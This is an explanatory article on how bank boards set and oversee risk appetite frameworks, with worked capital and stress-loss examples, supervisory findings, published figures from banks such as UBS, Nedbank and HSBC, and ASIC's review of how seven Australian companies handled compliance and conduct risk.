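# Board-Approved Risk Appetite Frameworks in Banks

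## What a risk appetite framework is and who runs it

A risk appetite framework is the set of documents, limits and procedures that a bank's board of directors uses to decide how much risk the bank may take and to enforce that decision. The central document is the risk appetite statement, which the board approves. Numerical limits divide the total risk among the bank's businesses, regular reports compare the bank's actual positions with those limits, and written procedures specify who must act when a position exceeds its limit. The chief risk officer (CRO), the executive who leads the bank's risk function, monitors the limits. Some banks worked this way before the 2008 financial crisis. Supervisors pressed the others to do so afterward, and large banks generally have a framework now.

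Suppose a bank has $30 billion of high-quality capital, mostly shareholders' money, and its regulators require it to keep at least $22 billion. The board writes in its statement that the bank should lose no more than $3 billion in a severe market shock. That limit is too general for traders to apply, so the chief executive (CEO), the CRO and the chief financial officer (CFO) specify the shock, say a jump of two percentage points in interest rates while share prices halve, and then divide up the $3 billion. Trading as a whole gets $900 million, and the desk that deals in government bonds gets $60 million of that. The desk's bonds would lose about 10 percent of their value in the shock, so it can hold $600 million of them. A trader who already has $580 million and wants another $50 million must sell something, hedge, or ask for a higher limit.

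Bank supervisors from ten countries interviewed directors and executives at fourteen global institutions for the Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Developments in Risk Appetite Frameworks and IT Infrastructure* (2010). Many of the institutions did not routinely use stress-test results when they set limits, although most agreed that they should.

### The terms and how they nest

The Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation for the G20 countries, set out the standard vocabulary in *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013). It wrote the definitions because banks and supervisors were using the same words to mean different things.

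Risk capacity is the most risk the bank could take with its current resources before breaching its obligations. In capital terms, the invented bank could lose roughly $8 billion, the difference between the capital it has and the capital it must keep. The Financial Stability Board also counts liquidity, duties to depositors and customers, and the bank's systems and expertise. A bank with plenty of capital still has very little capacity for a complicated derivative if nobody there can value it.

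Risk appetite is the amount and types of risk the board is willing to take, and it must fit within the bank's risk capacity. Here the appetite is $3 billion, which leaves $5 billion of capacity as a cushion. The Senior Supervisors Group told the firms it interviewed that capacity is a maximum that a firm need not plan to reach.

The risk appetite statement puts that choice in writing. The Financial Stability Board says it should include figures tied to earnings, capital or liquidity, and written descriptions of risks that are hard to measure, such as misconduct and money laundering. It should cover the risks the bank wants to avoid as well as those it will accept.

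A risk limit allocates part of the risk appetite to a business, a legal entity, a type of risk or a concentration of exposures. The $900 million and the $60 million are both limits. The risk profile is the risk the bank is running on a given date, measured before and, where relevant, after hedges and other protections.

When the framework works, each business's profile is under its limit, the limits together keep the bank within its appetite, and the appetite is within capacity. Unlike the limits and the appetite, the profile can change without anyone deciding to change it. If the desk holds $580 million of bonds while its trader is on holiday, and the risk staff conclude that the shock would reduce the bonds' value by 11 percent rather than 10, the estimated loss rises from $58 million to $63.8 million. That puts the desk over its limit even though it hasn't bought anything.

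The framework is the name for all of this together with the roles, reports and procedures that put it into effect. The Financial Stability Board leaves three things outside: the process of setting strategy, the business plan, and the models and systems that measure risk. The last exclusion matters a good deal. If the model puts the loss at 10 percent and the bonds then fall by 20, a desk that has obeyed its limit to the dollar can lose $120 million, twice what the executives allotted to it. (Many banks also speak of "risk tolerance", sometimes meaning appetite and sometimes a limit. The Financial Stability Board dropped the term for simplicity.)

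### Why supervisors asked for frameworks

In November 2008, during the financial crisis, supervisors asked twenty large financial firms to grade their own risk management against 188 recommendations from recent studies. The firms responded in the first quarter of 2009, and all twenty gave themselves full marks for their governance policies and for the roles and responsibilities in their governance.

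The Senior Supervisors Group's *Risk Management Lessons from the Global Banking Crisis of 2008* (2009) reports that most firms could produce little evidence that directors actively set or monitored the risk appetite, or understood where the firm stood relative to it. Supervisors graded firms lower than the firms graded themselves, partly because firms had credited themselves with improvements they had only planned. Few boards were willing to combine their separate limits into one overall figure, so a board could have approved every limit and still not know the total. Risk appetite statements also often left out what the firm would do if it lost capital or breached a limit.

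Strictly speaking, the supervisors found only that evidence was missing. They relied on what firms submitted and on follow-up interviews with fifteen of them, and a board may understand more than its paperwork shows. But several firms admitted that the risks they had been taking differed from what their boards believed. This admission is the most persuasive evidence in the review because it was embarrassing to make to a supervisor.

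Directors were ignorant partly because their banks were slow to add up their exposures. A director can compare a bank's risk profile with its appetite only if someone can total that profile. As late as 2010, the Senior Supervisors Group found firms that needed days or weeks to do this accurately, and few could do it within a business day. In a falling market, a two-week-old total no longer reflects the bank's current risk.

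By the time of that 2010 review, most of the fourteen institutions had a risk appetite statement, though more than half reported that theirs had been in effect for a year or less. The frameworks ranged from short and qualitative to long and full of numbers, and none contained everything the supervisors regarded as better practice. Nearly all the boards were spending more time on risk than before the crisis, but many still took no active part in writing the statement.

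The review also includes anecdotes about frameworks that changed decisions. One firm's statement required the board and senior managers to understand every risk the firm took, so it left a profitable business that later caused other firms heavy losses. Another had a policy of shrinking businesses outside its core, and before the crisis hit it halved its stock of subprime assets awaiting sale to investors. These cases are encouraging but hard to weigh, because the firms are anonymous, were describing their own good judgment after the event, and must have been early adopters, since both decisions came before the losses. Some of the firms with less developed frameworks could not name any decision their framework had influenced. The review's fourteen sets of interviews cannot show whether good frameworks produce good decisions or well-run banks are simply more likely to write good frameworks.

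Progress after that was slow, and in October 2011 the Financial Stability Board reported that effective frameworks were still not widespread. A review of its members' practices in early 2013 led to the Principles that November.

### Who does what

The Financial Stability Board makes a bank's board of directors responsible for approving the risk appetite framework and statement. The directors must then regularly compare the bank's risk profile with its risk appetite, question anything that falls outside that appetite, and hold the CEO accountable for the framework.

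The CEO, CRO and CFO draft the appetite for the board's approval, then translate it into limits for the businesses. Their duties overlap heavily on paper, since the Principles give all three the job of developing or establishing the appetite, and differ mostly in emphasis. The CFO connects the appetite to budgets and pay. The CRO monitors the limits independently, reports to the board on the bank's position, and escalates serious breaches. The CEO's contribution is harder to define as a formal duty, but the Senior Supervisors Group thought it crucial because the process seemed to work less well where the CEO did not strongly support the framework.

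Under the Financial Stability Board's division of labor, the heads of the businesses, rather than the risk function, own the risk and are responsible for keeping within the limits. Whoever runs the bond desk's division answers for its $60 million, must track the positions, and must report a breach promptly to the CRO and senior management. Internal audit checks everybody, including the CRO. Its staff examine whether people are catching and reporting breaches, whether the measurement techniques are sound, and whether the framework is well designed, and they report their findings to the board. Banks and supervisors commonly call the businesses, the risk function and internal audit the "three lines of defense".

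The executives bound by the risk appetite also draft it, which is an obvious weakness, so the design depends on directors challenging them. In 2010 the Senior Supervisors Group found that boards typically relied on a few members who understood the firm's exposures, and that most boards passively accepted whatever kinds of information management chose to give them. One director complained that he could not count on many of his colleagues to think through a difficult risk question with him.

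#### Independence from the businesses

The people who measure risk cannot work for the people who take it, because their estimates determine how much risk the bank's limits allow. The bond desk's limit is $60 million of estimated loss, based on a judgment that the bonds would fall by 10 percent. If that judgment were 8 percent, the desk could hold $750 million of bonds instead of $600 million under the same limit. Traders earn more when they can hold more, so an analyst whose bonus and promotion depend on the head of the desk has an incentive to choose 8 percent.

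The Senior Supervisors Group's 2009 letter to the Financial Stability Board listed failings from before 2008, including arrangements that gave risk takers status and influence at the expense of independent risk managers. By then, firms were changing their reporting lines. At most of them, risk staff placed inside a business formally reported to the chief risk officer and had only a weaker, secondary reporting line to the head of that business. A few firms had not yet made this change.

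That protects the analyst, but the CRO has a similar problem one level up, because the CEO is responsible for the bank's profits as well as its safety. US rules address this by requiring the CRO of a bank holding company with $50 billion to $100 billion in assets to report directly to both the CEO and the board's risk committee (Code of Federal Regulations, 2023). The company must also make sure that the CRO's pay is consistent with an objective assessment of the company's risks. Some of the boards in the 2010 review went further and gave the risk committee a direct role in the CRO's review and pay. One board reconvened its risk committee because the CRO had missed the meeting at which an important issue came up, and another refused a business's request for a higher limit at the height of the crisis.

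The CRO should still stay in contact with the businesses. The Senior Supervisors Group found frameworks stronger where the CRO worked closely with business heads, and a risk officer who never talks to the bond desk will not understand what it holds. The difficulty is staying close enough to know the positions while having someone other than the business heads decide the CRO's pay.

#### Approving and noting

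At some institutions, senior management approves the risk appetite statement and the board only "receives" or "notes" it. The wording may be identical to that of a board-approved statement, but management has set its own limit and informed the directors of it. If the board had approved a limit of $3 billion, an executive who wanted $4 billion would have to return to the board and argue for the increase.

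The Financial Stability Board observes that boards that approve the statement tend to understand the bank's risk appetite better than boards that only note it. It gives no data, and the cause could run the other way, since directors who care about risk are more likely to insist on approving the statement. Because a board can also approve a statement without scrutinizing it, the Financial Stability Board tells supervisors to read the minutes and question directors. The more engaged boards that the Senior Supervisors Group met in 2010 sent management's drafts back, sometimes several times, before they were satisfied.

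### What the rules require

In the United States, the most explicit text is a set of guidelines adopted in 2014 by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The OCC cited the Financial Stability Board's Principles when it adopted them (Federal Register, 2014). The guidelines call on national banks with at least $50 billion in assets to have a comprehensive written risk appetite statement, which the board or one of its committees should approve. In December 2025 the OCC proposed raising the threshold to $700 billion, which would cut the number of institutions covered from 38 to eight (Federal Register, 2025). The change was not on the OCC's list of final rules in early September 2026. Separately, the Federal Reserve's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations set risk-management and risk-committee requirements for bank holding companies with $100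 billion or more in assets, and the committee must review reports from the chief risk officer at least quarterly. In the European Union, the Capital Requirements Directive requires a bank's management body to approve its strategies and policies for taking and managing risk, and significant banks to have a risk committee that advises on appetite. A revision that member states had to apply from January 2026 extends those strategies to environmental, social and governance risks. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority expects boards to own a measurable statement of risk appetite. Australia is the most direct, requiring a board-approved risk appetite statement in its prudential standard on risk management, CPS 220. The Australian regulator opened a review of its wider governance standards in March 2025.

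In the American proposal, the OCC also questions whether rules of this kind are worth having. It describes its own guidelines as extremely prescriptive and asks for comments on whether to rescind them altogether. It would still expect the thirty excluded institutions to maintain robust frameworks, but they could design their own, and the OCC would stop assessing their internal processes against a detailed standard. *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted a broader rule directing their examiners to concentrate on material financial risks. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* contrasts that focus with concerns about process and documentation.

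The OCC's concern about paperwork is reasonable, since all twenty firms gave themselves full marks for governance in early 2009, when much of the industry had just needed public support to survive. But "process" includes whether directors know how much risk their bank is running, and in 2009 several did not. Examiners will probably find this ignorance late if they wait for it to appear as a material financial risk, and it is easier to find in the board papers.

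## Setting how much loss the board will accept

A board usually sets a limit on its bank's losses by starting with the capital the bank must keep, adding a margin, and treating any capital above that total as the amount the bank may lose in a bad scenario. The calculation is simple, but choosing the margin and the scenario is hard. Either can change a great deal while the written statement stays nearly the same.

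### From capacity to a permitted loss

A second invented bank has $27 billion of CET1, the highest-quality capital. Regulators compare that capital with the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which safer assets count for less than their face value. A loan to an unrated company typically counts in full, while a bond issued by the bank's own government may count as zero. This bank has $200 billion of risk-weighted assets, so its CET1 ratio is 13.5 percent.

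Its regulators require 10.5 percent, or $21 billion, which makes the bank's risk capacity a loss of $6 billion. The board wants 11.5 percent, or $23 billion, to remain after a severe stress. The bank's risk appetite is therefore a stress loss of $4 billion, and the other $2 billion of capacity is a cushion. As a formula:

permitted loss = CET1 capital now − (minimum ratio after the stress × risk-weighted assets after the stress)

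The $4 billion is the total fall in CET1 capital during the stress, counting earnings as well as losses on loans and trades. If the bank still earned $1 billion from its ordinary business in the bad year and paid no dividend, it could lose $5 billion on loans and trades, ignoring tax, and stay within its appetite. UBS's *Annual Report 2025* describes a stress test that also takes account of earnings. UBS estimates its losses together with the fees, interest and trading income it would no longer earn, less any savings on expenses.

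Standard Chartered would not be insolvent if it fell below 10.5 percent, but it would face restrictions on discretionary distributions such as dividends. Standard Chartered's *Pillar 3 Disclosure Report 30 June 2025* reaches that threshold by adding up the bank's basic requirement, an extra requirement specific to the bank, and several buffers. Few boards would plan to use the buffers, even though regulators created them to absorb losses and the bank's real capacity is therefore arguably larger than the $6 billion here. A bank that has to cancel its dividend in the middle of a crisis alarms the lenders it depends on. Standard Chartered expects to keep a further margin above the threshold.

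The Financial Stability Board tells banks not to default to regulatory limits or simply copy their peers, but its Principles contain no formula for the size of the cushion. The invented bank's $2 billion cushion is just enough for it to meet its requirement if the scenario occurs and the loss is $6 billion, 50 percent more than the $4 billion estimate. Directors who distrust their bank's models should want a bigger cushion, but each additional percentage point ties up another $2 billion. If shareholders expect a 10 percent return, the bank must then earn an extra $200 million of profit a year.

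The permitted loss can also rise without the board becoming more willing to take risk. The Senior Supervisors Group notes that a firm can increase its capacity by adding capital. If this bank sold $1 billion of new shares, its capacity would rise to $7 billion and its permitted loss to $5 billion, with the minimum still at 11.5 percent.

### When risk-weighted assets rise

So far the bank's risk-weighted assets have stayed at $200 billion through the stress. In a real crisis the total often rises. Loans carry higher weights as borrowers' finances deteriorate, and companies draw on credit lines that the bank has already promised them. Exchange rates can also raise the total. UBS reports in dollars but lends heavily in Swiss francs. In 2025 the gross exposure from loans and similar products in its personal and corporate bank grew by $37 billion, to $465 billion. UBS attributes most of that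 increase to the dollar's fall against the franc and to new lending.

The effect on the invented bank is large:

| Risk-weighted assets after the stress | CET1 capital needed for 11.5% | Permitted loss | CET1 ratio after a $4bn loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200bn | $23.00bn | $4.00bn | 11.50% |
| $210bn | $24.15bn | $2.85bn | 10.95% |
| $220bn | $25.30bn | $1.70bn | 10.45% |
| $230bn | $26.45bn | $0.55bn | 10.00% |

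If risk-weighted assets rise by a tenth, a loss of $4 billion takes the bank below the 10.5 percent capital ratio its regulators require. The bank then can't pay its dividend freely, even though the loss is within the limit the board approved. If risk-weighted assets reach about $235 billion, the bank needs all of its current capital to have a ratio of 11.5 percent, so the permitted loss falls to zero.

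The remedy is to express the appetite as a capital ratio and recalculate the permitted dollar loss for each scenario, estimating the effect on both capital and risk-weighted assets. UBS's stress test covers both. Executives may point out that the bank could reduce its risk-weighted assets in a crisis by selling assets and lending less. That might work, but other banks would be trying to sell at the same time, so a board should be wary of a permitted loss that relies on quick sales at good prices.

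### Choosing the scenario

A loss limit of $4 billion is meaningful only if it specifies the event that causes the loss. For example, in the 2025 stress test by the European Banking Authority, the EU's banking regulator, the Spanish bank Santander started with a leverage ratio (capital divided by total exposures, without risk weights) of 4.78 percent. The ratio rose to 5.79 percent under the baseline scenario, a forecast of fairly ordinary conditions. Under the adverse scenario, it fell to 4.27 percent, then recovered to 4.45 percent by the end of the test.

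Santander's lowest point came before the end of the scenario, so a board also has to decide whether its minimum applies throughout or only on the last day. A bank that met 11.5 percent only on the last day could have spent a year below its regulatory requirement before then.

A board can also loosen its risk appetite by accident. Suppose the invented bank's severe scenario includes a 30 percent fall in house prices, which would cause a $4 billion loss on its current loans and investments. The bank's economists then decide that a 20 percent fall is more plausible, which cuts the projected loss on the same assets to $2.8 billion. In its statement, the board still promises 11.5 percent after a severe stress. But the businesses can now take on another $1.2 billion of losses under the scenario, and over the next year they do so by replacing safer loans with riskier ones that carry the same regulatory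 weight.

By the end of that year, the bank would lose $4 billion in the milder scenario, which is the most the board permits. If losses grow in proportion, the original scenario would now cost about $5.7 billion and leave the bank with $21.3 billion of capital, only $300 million above its requirement. Directors who compared this year's statement with last year's would find no difference.

At least once a year, the risk committee of UBS's board approves a "binding scenario", which the bank uses to monitor its exposure against its minimum capital, earnings and leverage objectives. The 2025 scenario was a global crisis in which trade falls, China's economy has a hard landing, and Greece, Cyprus and some emerging markets default. For 2026 UBS switched to a global trade war scenario, with American protectionism and retaliation, rising inflation, a deep contraction and a weaker dollar against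 the franc.

Given the politics of the time, the switch looks sensible. It also changes how much of the bank's risk appetite each position uses. A loan to a fragile emerging-market government would probably look worse in the global crisis scenario than in the trade war scenario, where a weaker dollar would raise the dollar value of UBS's Swiss loans. Whether the switch tightened or loosened UBS's appetite overall depends on what the bank holds.

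Freezing the scenario would be a poor way to stop this drift, because traders and lenders learn which risks it penalizes and have an incentive to move into the others. At the firms where stress tests influenced limits, senior managers told the Senior Supervisors Group that no single test captures all of a firm's risks. The more developed frameworks included a periodic review of whether the scenarios were still relevant. When a scenario changes, the board can ask for the loss on the bank's current positions under both the old and the new one. In the example, directors who saw both figures, $4 billion and $2.8 billion, would know they were being asked to approve $1.2 billion of extra risk.

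They can also run the exercise backward to find which events might push the bank outside its appetite or capacity, something the Financial Stability Board wants banks to understand. For the invented bank, they would start with a $6 billion loss and ask what would cause it. If the answer is a combination of events that none of them finds very surprising, the appetite is too high.

### What other measures add and miss

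Boards rarely rely on one figure. *Risk Appetite Frameworks* (2014), by the credit portfolio managers' association IACPM and the accounting firm PwC, surveyed 78 banks, insurers and development banks. About half the respondents used a short statement for the whole institution, typically with five to ten numerical targets. Around 68 percent said their top binding constraint at the institution level was regulatory capital requirements driven by stress tests. The answers are self-reported and more than a decade old, but they suggest that stress tests had become considerably more important since the supervisors' interviews in 2010.

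Capital after stress is useful because it measures whether the bank could take the loss and still meet its requirements, but it omits cash. A bank can have plenty of capital on paper, mostly invested in thirty-year mortgages, and still be unable to repay depositors who want their money immediately.

The *liquidity survival period* is how long a bank could meet withdrawals and other payments in a stress without new borrowing. If a bank has $40 billion of cash and easily sold bonds, and loses $10 billion of funding in the first week and $5 billion each week after that, it survives for seven weeks. If it loses $25 billion in the first week instead, it survives for four. The result depends heavily on how fast depositors withdraw their money, which nobody knows in advance. The Financial Stability Board gives a severe example in which a bank loses all access to unsecured funding markets for up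 to twelve months.

The regulatory version is the liquidity coverage ratio, which compares a bank's liquid assets with its net outflows over thirty days of stress. UBS's *2025 financial performance* puts the group's ratio at 183 percent at the end of the year, which would mean 55 days of survival only if money kept leaving at the same pace. Some banks set themselves stricter tests than regulators do. For example, Capitec's *Risk Management Report 2026* describes internal liquidity measures at the South African bank that are more conservative than the international minimum.

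A survival period also doesn't limit losses. A bank that has made many bad loans can have enough cash to last a year and still be insolvent at the end of it. The worst scenario for cash may also differ from the worst one for capital, which is why UBS uses separate scenarios for its liquidity tests.

*Earnings volatility.* A board might require that an ordinary recession cut annual profit by no more than $1.5 billion. Executives can check this limit against results every quarter, and it gives a warning well before the bank's capital is in danger. The largest global banks in the IACPM and PwC survey listed earnings volatility among their five main constraints. However, earnings volatility can understate the risk of a business that usually makes a little money and occasionally loses a great deal. A desk that sells protection against corporate defaults might collect $100 million a year for nine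 years, making the bank's profits look steadier, and then pay out $3 billion in the tenth.

Macquarie's *FY26 Annual Report* shows that the Australian group made a net trading profit on 218 of 261 trading days in the year to March 2026. This record is good evidence of how trading goes on ordinary days, but only weak evidence of what would happen in a crash. Rather than relying on it to manage risk, Macquarie examines worst-case outcomes, often through stress tests, and asks whether they would be acceptable.

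*Target credit rating.* A board may decide that its bank should keep a single-A rating. This appeals to directors because lenders care about ratings and an outsider assigns them. But a rating reflects much that the bank doesn't control, so the bank could miss or meet its target for reasons unrelated to its own decisions. S&P Global Ratings (2025) gave Nedbank, another South African bank, a positive outlook that mirrored its outlook on South Africa, and expected to change the bank's rating or outlook if it changed the country's. S&P also forecast that its own risk-adjusted measure of Nedbank's capital would improve, largely because it saw less economic risk in South Africa.

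A rating is also hard to apply lower down in the bank. The Financial Stability Board asks for measures that a bank can add up and divide among its businesses, and a bank can't divide a rating. Partly for this reason, many respondents to the IACPM and PwC survey still used economic capital, an estimate from a bank's own models of the capital it needs to absorb losses at a chosen level of probability. They found it the easiest measure to divide, and they liked being able to model how gains in one business might offset losses in another. But those offsets may be unreliable. UBS warns that it could suffer material losses if correlations under stress differ markedly from the ones in its models.

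For most banks, capital after stress and a survival period are the two essential measures, because a bank can fail by running out of either capital or cash. An earnings limit is a useful early warning, and a target rating works better as a check on the other measures than as the appetite itself. None of these measures deals well with misconduct or breaches of the law, which need a different kind of appetite.

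### What banks publish

UBS's published objectives have the same structure as the invented bank's. UBS aims to have enough capital, earnings, funding and liquidity to protect its businesses and exceed the regulatory minimums in a severe stress. It reported a CET1 ratio of 14.4 percent at the end of 2025, but that is before any stress. To work out how much of its appetite UBS was using, an outsider would also need the stress loss, the change in risk-weighted assets and the minimum ratio the board wants to keep. UBS gives detailed analyses of its stress losses to the Swiss regulator.

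Nedbank's board sets a target range for the CET1 ratio at which the bank intends to operate. Nedbank Group's *Pillar 3 Capital Adequacy, Leverage and Liquidity Disclosures at 31 December 2025* (2026) gives the range as 11 to 12 percent and the actual ratio as 12.9 percent. By June 2026, the ratio had fallen to 12.6 percent, still above the range, according to Nedbank Group's *Pillar 3 Risk and Capital Management Report* (2026). The range is comparable to the invented bank's 13.5 percent before the stress, not the 11.5 percent that must remain afterward. A ratio above the range does not endanger depositors, but it means that Nedbank has more capital than its board planned for, and shareholders will expect a return on it.

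### Which comes first, the appetite or the business plan

Every year the board approves both a risk appetite and a business plan, and the two can conflict. Suppose the invented bank's businesses propose a growth plan that would raise risk-weighted assets to $212 billion by the end of the year and the loss in the severe scenario to $4.8 billion. Retained profits would raise CET1 capital to $28 billion over the same period. If risk-weighted assets stayed at $212 billion through the stress, the bank would be left with $23.2 billion of CET1 capital, or 10.9 percent of risk-weighted assets. That is about $1.2 billion short of the board's minimum.

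If the board sets the appetite first, the executives must shrink the plan, buy hedges or raise more capital. If the plan comes first, the board lowers the minimum to 10.9 percent so that the plan complies. The bank would still be above its regulatory requirement, but its cushion after the stress would shrink from $2 billion to a little over $900 million.

The argument for setting the risk appetite before the business plan is that a limit calculated from the plan can't restrain it. The Senior Supervisors Group warned that a framework loses its usefulness if a firm keeps adapting it to justify new opportunities. Business plans also tend to be most ambitious after several good years, when losses have been low and people have lowered their estimates of future losses.

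On the other hand, a board that picks a ratio in the abstract doesn't know what it is giving up. It might turn down good business to protect half a percentage point that nobody can justify, or set a minimum so low that no plan would approach it. The Financial Stability Board leans toward this view when it defines appetite as the risk a bank will take to achieve its objectives and business plan. But in the same document, it also says the framework sets the boundaries within which management pursues the strategy.

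In practice banks revise their strategy and risk appetite in light of each other. UBS evaluates its appetite objectives during the annual business planning process, and then its board approves them. At Macquarie the risk group reviews the strategy independently, and the strategy and the review both inform the annual review of appetite. Macquarie uses stress tests both to calibrate its risk tolerances and to check that its strategy stays within its appetite. Using stress tests for both purposes saves effort but carries some risk of circularity, because the plan will pass if its own results determine the tolerance. The risk group's independent review guards against this only if the chief risk officer is willing to object.

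IACPM and PwC describe a typical cycle. The board and senior management give the businesses goals and a broad risk appetite, and the businesses respond with plans. Staff then stress the combined plan and adjust it until the plan, capital, liquidity and appetite are consistent. Many institutions fell short of this. Respondents' main reason for having a framework was to influence strategy and planning, but in 75 to 85 percent of the institutions the planning staff had little or no part in developing, running or monitoring it. Strategy, budgets, capital plans and risk appetite often followed different calendars, and one large global bank needed several attempts to synchronize them. A bank that finishes its budget before the board discusses risk appetite is in effect putting the plan first, regardless of its policy.

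A bank may also decide that a particular deal is worth going outside its usual capital range. After HSBC bought out the other shareholders of Hang Seng Bank, it needed to rebuild its capital. HSBC's *Annual Results 2025* commits the bank to retaining capital and starting no new share buybacks until its CET1 ratio is back in the target range. The range didn't prevent the deal, but HSBC's shareholders bear a cost in the buybacks they don't receive.

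The board should probably set the minimum ratio before it sees how much the plan would lose. The reasons for choosing 11.5 percent (the regulatory requirement, errors in the models and lenders' nervousness) have little to do with how much the businesses want to grow. The plan can then determine how much of the $4 billion the bank uses. Directors can still accept 10.9 percent if the plan persuades them, but they should vote on that change separately, after seeing how much smaller the cushion would be.

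## Setting an appetite for risks that are hard to measure

A board can use a capital calculation to set a limit on losses from loans and trades, but the calculation helps little with broken laws, mistreated customers or a damaged reputation. Bankers call most of these non-financial risks, a poor label because they cost banks money. In *Launch of ASIC's report on director and officer oversight of non-financial risk*, Shipton (2019) put the Australian financial sector's bill for repaying customers and catching up on compliance in the billions of dollars. At the time, Shipton chaired the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates the country's companies and financial markets.

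### Why a loss figure doesn't work

ASIC's *Director and officer oversight of non-financial risk report* (2019) covers operational, compliance and conduct risk. Operational risk is the risk of loss when processes, people or systems fail. Compliance risk is the risk of penalties, losses or a damaged reputation after a company breaks a law, rule or code. Conduct risk is the risk that managers or staff behave unethically or unlawfully.

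Suppose a bank's billing system charges 200,000 customers $40 a year for a service they don't receive. The error adds $8 million a year to the bank's income, slightly inflating its profits, and its risk reports show no problem. When someone finds the error after five years, the bank owes $40 million in refunds plus interest, must pay for a review of 200,000 accounts, and doesn't yet know what the regulator and the courts will require. The bank couldn't have compared that total with a limit at the start because nobody knew the error existed.

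A bank can estimate the loss on its bonds by listing them and multiplying by an assumed fall in price, but it has no comparable list for compliance risk. It can count past breaches, but the count depends on how hard it looks for them. A bank that doubles its compliance staff may well report more breaches the following year, even if it obeys the law just as well as before.

Reputational risk is harder still, because the damage usually follows from another problem, such as a fraud, a long outage or a court case. A bank can count complaints and survey its customers, but by the time those figures worsen, much of the harm has happened.

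There is also an awkwardness about writing the number down. Directors can say they are willing to lose $4 billion in a crash. They can't comfortably say they are willing to break the law 50 times a year, even if the bank broke it 80 times last year. So they write that the bank has a "low appetite" for compliance risk, or "zero tolerance" for breaches. The first phrase doesn't tell a manager whether 80 breaches is too many. The second does, but it also makes every year a failure. (AI developers meet a similar difficulty when they define a dangerous ability in words.)

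### What seven Australian boards wrote

ASIC's review followed a royal commission into misconduct in Australian finance and focused mainly on compliance. It covered seven large listed companies: the four biggest banks (ANZ, Commonwealth Bank, National Australia Bank and Westpac), the insurer IAG, and the wealth managers AMP and IOOF. ASIC used its compulsory powers to obtain more than 29,000 documents, including minutes and papers from boards and their risk committees. It also held 60 voluntary interviews with directors and executives.

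All seven companies had a board-approved risk appetite statement. Six had set an appetite for compliance risk, with measures that showed whether they were within it. Only two of the seven had measures that showed when they were approaching its limit. The seventh company had written "not applicable" for its listed parent and left the appetite for compliance risk to its subsidiaries, although it didn't appear to do this for financial risks. Its board had no standard of its own for judging the compliance reports it received.

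Some boards' appetite statements promised full compliance with all laws. Others expressed no appetite for intentional, deliberate or negligent breaches, and one described an extremely limited and shrinking tolerance. Another company had no appetite for "deliberate, material or notable systemic breaches". It counted material breaches but didn't measure whether any breach was deliberate or systemic, so its directors couldn't tell whether the company was staying within its appetite. Most of the companies that defined their appetite by the cause of a breach had the same problem, because they measured what had gone wrong but not why.

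### Turning a phrase into a limit

Suppose a bank with four million customer accounts states that it has "zero tolerance for overcharging customers". The board could keep an absolute rule that the bank never knowingly charges a fee the contract doesn't allow, and any suspected case could go straight to the board's risk committee. For mistakes, the board needs something that staff can measure. Each month, people who don't report to the product's managers could recheck the fees on 2,000 random accounts, and others could review how carefully the bank had tested its changes to fees and billing software.

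| | Wrong fees | Untested changes |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Accounts with a wrong fee, out of 2,000 | Share of the month's fee and billing changes that went live without a full test |
| Early-warning level | 6 accounts (0.3%) | 2% |
| Limit | 10 accounts (0.5%) | 5% |
| Response at the early-warning level | Within ten working days, the head of the product gives the CRO a cause and a repair date | The CRO's staff check every change planned for the next month |
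| Response above the limit | The bank suspends the fee, starts refunds within 30 days and tells the board's risk committee within five | No more changes go live until the CRO agrees |
| Still above the limit after three months | The board votes either to withdraw the product or to change the limit | The board votes either to replace the release process or to change the limit |

The bank still refunds every customer it finds it has overcharged, even in a month with only two errors. The limit determines when management must do more than issue refunds.

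Even if the true error rate is 0.3 percent, which is below the limit, chance will put the count above ten in about 4 percent of months, so the bank will occasionally suspend a fee unnecessarily. A sample of 200 accounts would cost less but be less reliable. If the true rate were 1 percent, twice the limit, it would contain no errors in about one month in seven.

Directors may still be reluctant to approve the new version, because an error rate of 0.5 percent across four million accounts means 20,000 overcharged customers. The old wording let directors avoid calculating that number, without protecting those customers.

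ASIC found one company whose compliance measures already worked in roughly this way. At the early-warning level, reported in amber, the board and management had to discuss the risk. At the intervention level, reported in red, the company was outside its appetite and had to act to get back within it.

### Leading and lagging indicators

A count of wrong fees is a lagging indicator because it measures harm that has already reached customers, while the share of untested changes is a leading indicator, which should rise before the harm does. Most of the measures ASIC saw were lagging and counted breaches of the law. A few companies had tried leading ones, such as counts of internal policy breaches or of problems that internal auditors had closed and then had to reopen. ASIC thought these needed more work before they could reliably show that a company was nearing its limit.

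Shipton recommended borrowing from workplace safety, where companies record near misses as well as injuries. If a hammer falls from a scaffold and lands beside someone, the site manager learns about the loose tools without anyone being hurt. A bank's equivalent might be a wrong fee that a clerk spots before the bills go out.

Near misses come to light only when people report them. If a manager loses part of a bonus because the count rose above a limit, the count will fall while the near misses continue. A board is probably better off using near misses to start a discussion and keeping hard limits for things that independent staff can check. A leading indicator also needs evidence that it predicts the problem. If untested changes turn out to cause no more wrong fees than tested ones, counting them measures only how orderly the bank's process is.

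The companies put much less effort into measuring these risks than financial ones. One had 88 measures for financial risk, broken down by country, product and subsidiary, but only 14 for non-financial risk, most of them single totals for the whole group. Another used just three measures to track compliance, and one of them had no early-warning level. More measures aren't necessarily better, but a group-wide total can stay flat while one subsidiary gets much worse.

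Some executives and directors also distrusted or didn't understand the measures they had. At one company the CRO doubted the accuracy of a compliance measure and expected to drop it, while the chair of the board's risk committee defended it and didn't know of any plan to drop it. At two companies ASIC met directors who couldn't explain the compliance measures in their risk appetite statement, or who interpreted them differently.

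### Years outside the appetite

ASIC found that some companies stayed outside their board-approved risk appetites for long periods. At one of the two unnamed companies it describes in detail, two of the three non-financial risks were outside appetite for all of 2017 and 2018, and the third was approaching its limit throughout. All three of the company's financial risks stayed within appetite over the same period.

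At the other company, one non-financial risk was outside appetite for 30 consecutive months, and another moved in and out of appetite over 30 months. In September 2018, 62 percent of the company's non-financial measures were outside appetite or close to falling outside it, compared with 6 percent of its financial measures. ASIC found that being outside appetite on non-financial risk was normal for several of the seven companies.

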